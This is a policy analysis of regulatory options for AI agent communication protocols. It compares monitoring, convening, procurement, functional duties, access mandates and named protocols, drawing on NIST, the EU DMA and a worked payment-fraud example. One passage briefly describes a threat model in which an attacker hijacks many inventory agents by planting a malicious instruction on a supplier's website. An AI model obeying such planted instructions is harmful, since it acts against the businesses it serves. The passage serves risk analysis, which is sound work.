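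Common formats don't guarantee a shared meaning either. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 agent protocols and found that most offer little help in clarifying or confirming what a message means. If a customer asks for a flight to Springfield, current protocols can deliver the request correctly but have no built-in way to ask which Springfield. An AI model can still ask, which is usually enough for an ordinary booking.

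An urgent order to stop may leave agents no time to ask for clarification. Du and colleagues note that AI models often take more than a second to respond, which is too slow for machines that must coordinate within a tenth of a second. The order also needs an exact meaning, so that agents know, for example, whether to finish a payment already in progress. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, would also fail if each unit interpreted its rules differently.

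AI translation therefore considerably weakens the case for requiring one format for bookings, invoices and other ordinary business. It has much less effect on the case for standardising a few urgent signals and the proof of who sent them.

### Keeping a required protocol replaceable

Even a narrow requirement can become outdated, so both the protocol and the law need a way to change. Engineers and regulators have four main remedies, each with weaknesses.

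#### Version negotiation

When two programs connect, each can list the protocol versions it supports, and they can use the newest one they share. MCP already does this. A firm can therefore adopt a new version and still connect with firms that haven't upgraded. In the two-firm example, A could switch and keep most of its profit while it waited for B to switch too.

An attacker may be able to force both sides to use an old version of the protocol. In 2014 Google researchers described POODLE, an attack that made web browsers fall back to an encryption method from 1996. Developers can reduce this risk by protecting the list of versions from tampering, but both sides must also refuse versions that are no longer safe.

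Negotiation can also fail when network equipment blocks an unfamiliar version number. Some equipment did this with version 1.3 of TLS, the encryption behind most web connections, so engineers had to make the new version look like the old one. Google's Chrome browser now regularly sends meaningless values in places reserved for future features, so that equipment makers notice early if their products can't handle change.

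#### A small core with extensions

A regulator could mandate only the parts that everyone must share, such as version negotiation, proof of identity and a stop signal, and leave everything else to extensions. Sharma and colleagues propose a small core for a different purpose, connecting agents from rival ecosystems. It would standardise web messaging, a way to keep track of a conversation, and where to find an agent and its instructions, but not the format of those instructions. Adding it to A2A and two other protocols took about 200 lines of code per protocol. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a request, compared with the 3.3 seconds the AI model took to write a reply.

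BGP shows how well extensions can work. It originally had room for only 65,536 network numbers, so engineers introduced longer ones in 2007. Updated routers use the long numbers with each other. The extension works because older routers don't need to understand the long numbers. They receive a placeholder and pass on the real numbers in an extra field. Security features usually belong in the core protocol, because a router that ignores a security check will still accept a false route.

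Extensions can also bring back lock-in. An Agent Card can require other agents to support a particular extension. If a dominant company required its own private extension, its agents could comply with the common protocol and still reject other companies' agents. Regulators would need to limit such requirements or make the company publish the extension for others to use.

#### Sunset dates

A sunset date ends support for an old version and gives everyone the same deadline, which addresses the fear of switching first. But regulators often have to postpone it. The payment card industry told businesses to stop relying on early versions of TLS by June 2016, then moved the deadline to June 2018 because many weren't ready. If companies come to expect a delay, they have less reason to prepare.

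MCP has released a new version about every four months. If the law required companies to support each one for two years, they would have to maintain about six at once, or two if only one version a year were compulsory.

The mandate could also expire unless the regulator renewed it. This would force the regulator to check whether the protocol was still needed and whether companies would keep using it voluntarily. A term of a few years might be reasonable for software, but it would suit ships and aircraft poorly, because owners might delay buying expensive equipment in the hope that the mandate would lapse.

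#### Rules that can follow a standard

When US agencies incorporate an outside standard into a regulation, they must name a particular edition. Later editions have no legal force until the agency amends the rule. This prevents a private standards body from changing people's legal duties by itself, but it can leave an outdated edition in force for years.

US rules for electronic health records offer a compromise. They name a version of each data standard, but software developers may instead use newer versions that the health department has approved after public comment. A rule for AI agents could work the same way, with A2A version 1.0 as the minimum and later versions allowed once the regulator approves them.

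The regulator would also need a faster way to withdraw approval from a version or algorithm that becomes dangerous. Normal rulemaking can take years, but Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their cryptography in about half a year. Acting that fast would leave companies little time to prepare, so the law would have to specify who can declare an emergency and how long agents may keep using the old version while their owners update them.

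## What regulators could require

A law that names one protocol is the heaviest of six instruments open to a regulator. The lightest involve no legal duty at all.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | Help with coordination | Lock-in risk | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the market | Nobody | None | None from the law | Finds problems, fixes none |
| Convene standard-setters | Nobody directly | Good if companies want the same thing | Low | Depends on who adopts the result |
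| Set purchasing conditions | Government buyers | Moderate | Low to moderate | Good for the government's own systems |
| Require functions | A regulator | Weak unless few methods qualify | Low | Good if someone tests the result |
| Make dominant firms admit rivals | A competition authority | Good for newcomers | Reduces dependence on one firm | Opens a new route for attackers |
| Write one protocol into law | A regulator | Strongest | Highest | One design to check, one design to break |

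### Monitoring the market

Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, argues that governments should mostly watch for now. He reasons that customers prefer agents that they can control and that can interact with websites and other agents, so companies already have good reason to build spending limits, undo functions and communication protocols.

Companies have less reason to prevent harm that spreads across the economy, because few customers choose an agent for its ability to prevent such harm. Chan gives the example of businesses that all manage their inventory with the same AI company's agent. An attacker could hijack all of these agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Chan thinks the case for government involvement is stronger for this kind of harm. He notes that the United States created its Financial Stability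 Oversight Council, which looks for risks across financial firms, only after the 2008 crisis.

Under Chan's plan, consumer protection agencies would test new agents, cybersecurity agencies would look for weaknesses, and statistical agencies would measure adoption. If they found serious problems, governments could convene companies, regulate them or set up new institutions. Chan thinks the only task that clearly needs government now is opening official ID systems. For example, a government could publish the key that verifies its digital IDs, so that a supplier's software could check the ID a company's agent presents. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets to people and companies by the end of 2026, which might be a starting point.

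Monitoring costs little beyond staff time, but an agency may need legal power to get useful data. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks developers to notify the government when agents exceed their limits in training or testing, but the practices are voluntary. (The title follows a September order that renamed AI.)

The main danger is waiting too long, since adding proof of identity to a format that everyone already uses is very expensive. Chan leaves open what evidence should trigger stronger action. A regulator could reduce the risk of delay by announcing a threshold in advance, such as large platforms turning away a certain share of properly identified agents.

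### Convening: NIST's agent initiative

A convening agency brings companies together to write a standard that none of them has to adopt. According to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation funds research on the security of open-source protocols.

Work on agent identity shows the pace of standards development. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. A2A reached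 version 1.0 while the paper was still open for public comment.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to prove later whether the person or the agent made a payment. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents than for a company's own, because a shop has almost no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The post concludes that the secure method must also be easy to use.

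Convening companies takes public money and engineers' time. It works best when the companies broadly agree, as they seemed to at a February panel in India with White House and Commerce Department officials and four large AI companies. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four supported open standards that let customers switch suppliers. The acting head of NIST's AI center cited red brake lights as something industry had standardised without a mandate, but a federal safety standard requires them, so the example better illustrates how an industry convention can become law.

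Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, appeared in state law and federal purchasing requirements within 18 months. Lawyers can also cite such guides in negligence cases as evidence of what a careful company would do. Companies may therefore end up bound by a text that never went through the public cost-benefit analysis that a major regulation would undergo.

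### Purchasing conditions: GOSIP and its rival

A government can limit a protocol requirement to the systems it buys. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for agents, along with tax benefits for companies that adopt open standards.

The best-known attempt was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), the US purchasing rule behind the failed push for OSI. The government published it in 1988 as a federal standard that specified which OSI protocols a product had to support. Agencies could apply for waivers, or buy a product that supported OSI and then run TCP/IP on it. Many did the second, which met the purchasing condition but meant paying for software they didn't use.

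OSI products arrived late, and TCP/IP came with widely used versions of the Unix operating system. Engineers had years of experience with TCP/IP, and most of the people an agency wanted to reach already used it.

But TCP/IP had also benefited from a mandate. The US Defense Department required every computer on its ARPANET network to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. In 1982 the network's managers had briefly blocked the old protocol to show the slower sites what would happen. The mandate worked because TCP/IP already ran on real computers and the department could disconnect anyone who refused, neither of which was true of GOSIP.

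Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial intelligence integration protocols standard (position)* takes a more cautious approach. It tells agencies to choose among five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and to fix known security risks before adopting one. This avoids relying on one standard to succeed, as GOSIP did, but agencies that choose different protocols may be unable to connect their agents. Even a flexible list needs regular updates, since this one includes IBM's ACP, which merged into A2A in 2025.

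Taxpayers are the first to bear the cost of a purchasing condition, and a supplier who dislikes it can sell to someone else, which limits the damage from a bad choice. The benefit is also limited, because a rule for government suppliers doesn't protect a shopper whose agent deals with a private store.

### Requiring functions

A functional duty is a performance standard for something an agent must be able to do, such as identify who is responsible for it or keep a record of its actions. The FAA's Remote ID rule for drones works partly this way. The rule specifies what a drone must broadcast and how well, and the FAA accepts technical standards as ways to comply. The agency accepted the first standard, from the standards body ASTM, in 2022, and manufacturers may propose others.

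Some companies already want something similar for agents. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises comments from two industry groups that call for durable logs of agents' purchases, clear records of who did what, and a distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. The groups submitted these comments to a voluntary programme, so they aren't necessarily asking for a law.

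Officials want identification for their own systems too. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, says agents need "a common identity system", according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He reasons that security teams used to give each user as little access as possible, whereas an agent working independently gets everything it needs. No such system yet covers all government agencies, but Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

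European banking shows what can go wrong with a functional duty. EU rules that took full effect in 2019 require banks to give licensed payment companies access to customers' accounts if the customers agree, but the rules don't name a technical standard. Banks in different countries adopted different standards, and many payment companies now pay an intermediary to handle the differences. In 2017, the United Kingdom's competition authority instead ordered the country's nine largest banks to use a common standard and fund the body that wrote it. The British order left banks less freedom than the functional approach but made it much easier to connect to all nine.

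A rule that requires a result is also harder to enforce than one that names a protocol. An inspector has to judge whether each company's method achieves the result, rather than just check for a particular format. For agents, this could mean trying to forge an ID or alter a log. Companies would probably pay most of the cost through audits, which smaller companies can least afford.

### Making dominant firms admit rivals

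Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask. The larger service must publish its technical terms, provide the connection free of charge and keep the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone between sender and recipient from reading a message. It may take measures to protect security and privacy only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

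The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, in September 2023. The duty applies first to messages between two people, then to groups after two years and calls after four. In the adoption condition, the duty raises p for a newcomer because its first customer can already reach people on WhatsApp.

Uptake has been very low. WhatsApp connected its first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Group chats followed in December 2026, more than a year after the two-year mark. Meta had said it would add them when its partners were ready. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that only one small app, Balsio, supports these group chats so far. Balsio is BirdyChat under a new name, according to *WhatsApp opens group chats to people on other messaging apps* (Telecompaper, 2026).

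Larger rivals chose not to connect. Signal and Threema, two apps known for privacy, said in 2024 that they didn't plan to because connecting could weaken their users' protection. Demand may also be weak, because anyone who wants to reach a WhatsApp user can install WhatsApp for free. A rival's AI agent has no such alternative if a platform refuses it, so requiring access might matter more for agents than it has for messaging.

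Article 7 covers messages between people, so it doesn't require Meta to admit other companies' AI assistants. The Commission used competition law instead. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days while the Commission completed an investigation, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It was the first such interim order since 2019. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" that subsidises competitors and said it would appeal. Stan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (2026) reports that the investigation has no deadline.

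The order could work in days because WhatsApp already had a connection for outside businesses and chatbots. Linking two encrypted messaging services takes much more engineering. Meta's objection also raises the question of who pays for the traffic, which any access duty for agents would have to settle. If access is free, the platform's other customers bear the cost, but a platform that can set any price can charge enough to keep rivals out.

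### Writing one protocol into law

Regulators get the strongest coordination by naming a protocol, since every company then knows what the others must use. Inspectors can also test every product against the same specification. AIS is the clearest example of this approach among the transport systems, and China's planned identity code would apply it to one layer of agent communication.

The EU's law on phone chargers shows why timing matters. In 2009 the European Commission persuaded phone makers to agree voluntarily to use micro-USB chargers. The reversible USB-C plug appeared in 2014. Since the end of 2024, EU law has required USB-C on new phones that charge by cable, and the Commission can update the requirement without a new act of parliament. A law requiring micro-USB in 2009 would have needed revision within about five years. Agent protocols are much more complex than plugs and change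 more often.

The main cost of mandating a protocol is converting existing systems to it. Companies that already use the protocol pay little, while their competitors have to rebuild working systems. A regulator that picks a protocol one company developed therefore gives that company an advantage, even if a non-profit now owns the specification.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No government is known to require AI agents in general to use a particular communication protocol.

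| Place | Main binding rules that affect agents | Closest thing to a required protocol |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties on disclosure and logging; competition orders | None |
| China | General AI rules, with compulsory agent security standards in preparation | A planned identity code |
| US federal government | Existing consumer, banking and other general laws | None; agent guidance is voluntary |
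| US states | Rules on bots, discrimination and government use of AI | None |

The EU's AI Act contains two functional duties. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but they don't have to tell another company's agent. High-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, must record events automatically. The law doesn't prescribe a log format, and the logging duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

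China is furthest along, although its identity code is still voluntary. It is also preparing a compulsory security standard that could affect every agent application without specifying a protocol. China may therefore combine a rule about what agents must do with a specific standard for one layer.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no US federal law or regulation aimed at AI agents as of October 2025. The federal approach since then has been mainly voluntary. In September 2026, technology executives signed a self-regulation framework at the White House, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026).

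State AI laws mostly concern how AI treats people. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing off a bot as a person to sell someone something or influence their vote. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems, then postponed it. A state could try to require a protocol for agents, but agents deal with each other across state lines, so companies might face incompatible requirements from different states. The federal government might also sue the state, because a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

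### Who would open the market, and who might capture it

Faveri and colleagues disagree with Chan about how far companies will open their systems. They write that interoperability won't emerge "from market forces alone", because the leading companies have an incentive to protect their closed systems. Chan accepts that companies may want to lock customers in, but at the time of writing he had not yet seen evidence that this was a problem for agent infrastructure.

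There is now evidence for both views. MCP spread among direct competitors though no law required it, as one would expect from Chan's argument. The WhatsApp dispute is the kind of exclusion that Faveri and colleagues feared, though the Commission hasn't finished its investigation and Meta disputes the order. AI companies may have adopted MCP because it helps them sell their own products, whereas opening WhatsApp would help Meta's rivals sell theirs.

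Faveri and colleagues are closer to Chan in their recommendations than in their predictions. Faveri and colleagues want international bodies to develop open standards and governments to encourage adoption, which is much weaker than requiring a protocol. Chan would support regulation if monitoring revealed a serious failure. Google's charitable arm funded the longer report by Faveri and colleagues, who declare no conflicts of interest.

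Other critics worry that regulation would strengthen the largest companies. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which discusses the comments NIST received on agent security, warns that complying with security standards costs smaller firms proportionally more. A €100,000 annual audit would take 10% of revenue at a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.01% at one with sales of €1 billion. Large companies can also send more engineers to standards meetings. Faveri and colleagues are also concerned about small firms, but they think a patchwork of inconsistent rules hurts small firms most.

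An ID that lets a court find the owner of a fraudulent agent could also let a government see which clinics, newspapers or political groups a person's agent contacts. Chan warns that monitoring systems could enable surveillance or leak information to attackers, and that people may therefore avoid infrastructure built by governments. He also doubts that every government has the technical skill to build it.

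The risk of tracking depends on the system's design. If a shop can check an ID without contacting a central registry, the registry has no record of the visit. Officials who want digital IDs and critics who fear tracking could both accept such a system if an intermediary kept the owner's name confidential. They would still have to agree on who can demand the name.

### A rule for agents that make payments

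EU law already imposes a functional duty on online payments made by people. Since 2019, the code that confirms a payment has had to be specific to the payment's amount and recipient. The law doesn't name a technology, but the card industry met the duty mostly with one protocol, 3-D Secure. Many shops weren't ready in 2019, so regulators delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020.

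A legislator might want a similar rule for agents that pay without asking a person each time. Requiring a person to approve every payment would be simpler, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

A functional duty might read:

1. The recipient and the payer's bank must be able to verify who authorised the agent to pay, up to what amount and until when.
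2. Nobody may be able to alter a permission or use it more often than the payer allowed.
3. The payer must be able to cancel a permission, and every company involved must keep a record of each payment.
4. Banks must refuse payments that don't meet these conditions.

A rule based on a named protocol, here an imaginary one called PayLink, might read:

1. Agents must request payments with PayLink version 1.0.
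2. Recipients and banks must accept valid PayLink requests and refuse all others.
3. The regulator may approve a later version after public consultation.

Banks would do most of the enforcement under either rule by refusing payments. Under the first rule, a small shop might have to support several methods or turn some customers' agents away, while under the second it would know exactly which software to install.

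Suppose researchers discover that PayLink 1.0 doesn't check whether a permission has already been used, so a dishonest shop can charge a customer €40 twice. Suppose also that under the functional duty, a quarter of agent payments use PayLink and the rest use three other methods.

| | Functional duty | Named protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at risk | 25% | 100% |
| Are companies that keep using version 1.0 breaking the law? | Yes, because a permission can be used twice | No |
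| Can they install a corrected version at once? | Yes | Only if it still counts as version 1.0 |
| What happens if PayLink is switched off? | The other methods continue | All agent payments stop |
| Does the regulator know who is affected? | Only after asking | Yes, everyone |

If agents make a million payments a day and thieves exploit one in every thousand that are at risk, thefts would cost €40,000 a day under the named protocol (1,000 × €40) and €10,000 a day under the functional duty. One coordinated correction under the named protocol might take 10 days, by which time losses would total €400,000. Losses under the functional duty would reach that total only if PayLink users took 40 days to make the correction.

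This favours the functional duty for a single flaw. But more methods also mean more flaws, so the average loss over many years depends mainly on how quickly companies correct each one. A named protocol could do better if its regulator can approve a correction within days. If the regulator must first hold a year-long consultation, and payments continue during it, the loss from this flaw rises to €14.6 million.

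The named protocol needs an emergency procedure that lets companies use a corrected version before the consultation ends. The functional duty needs at least one common method that every shop must accept, and a regulator who can quickly withdraw approval of that method. These amendments would make the two rules much more alike, but a company with a better method could use it immediately under the functional duty, while the named protocol would require it to persuade the regulator first.
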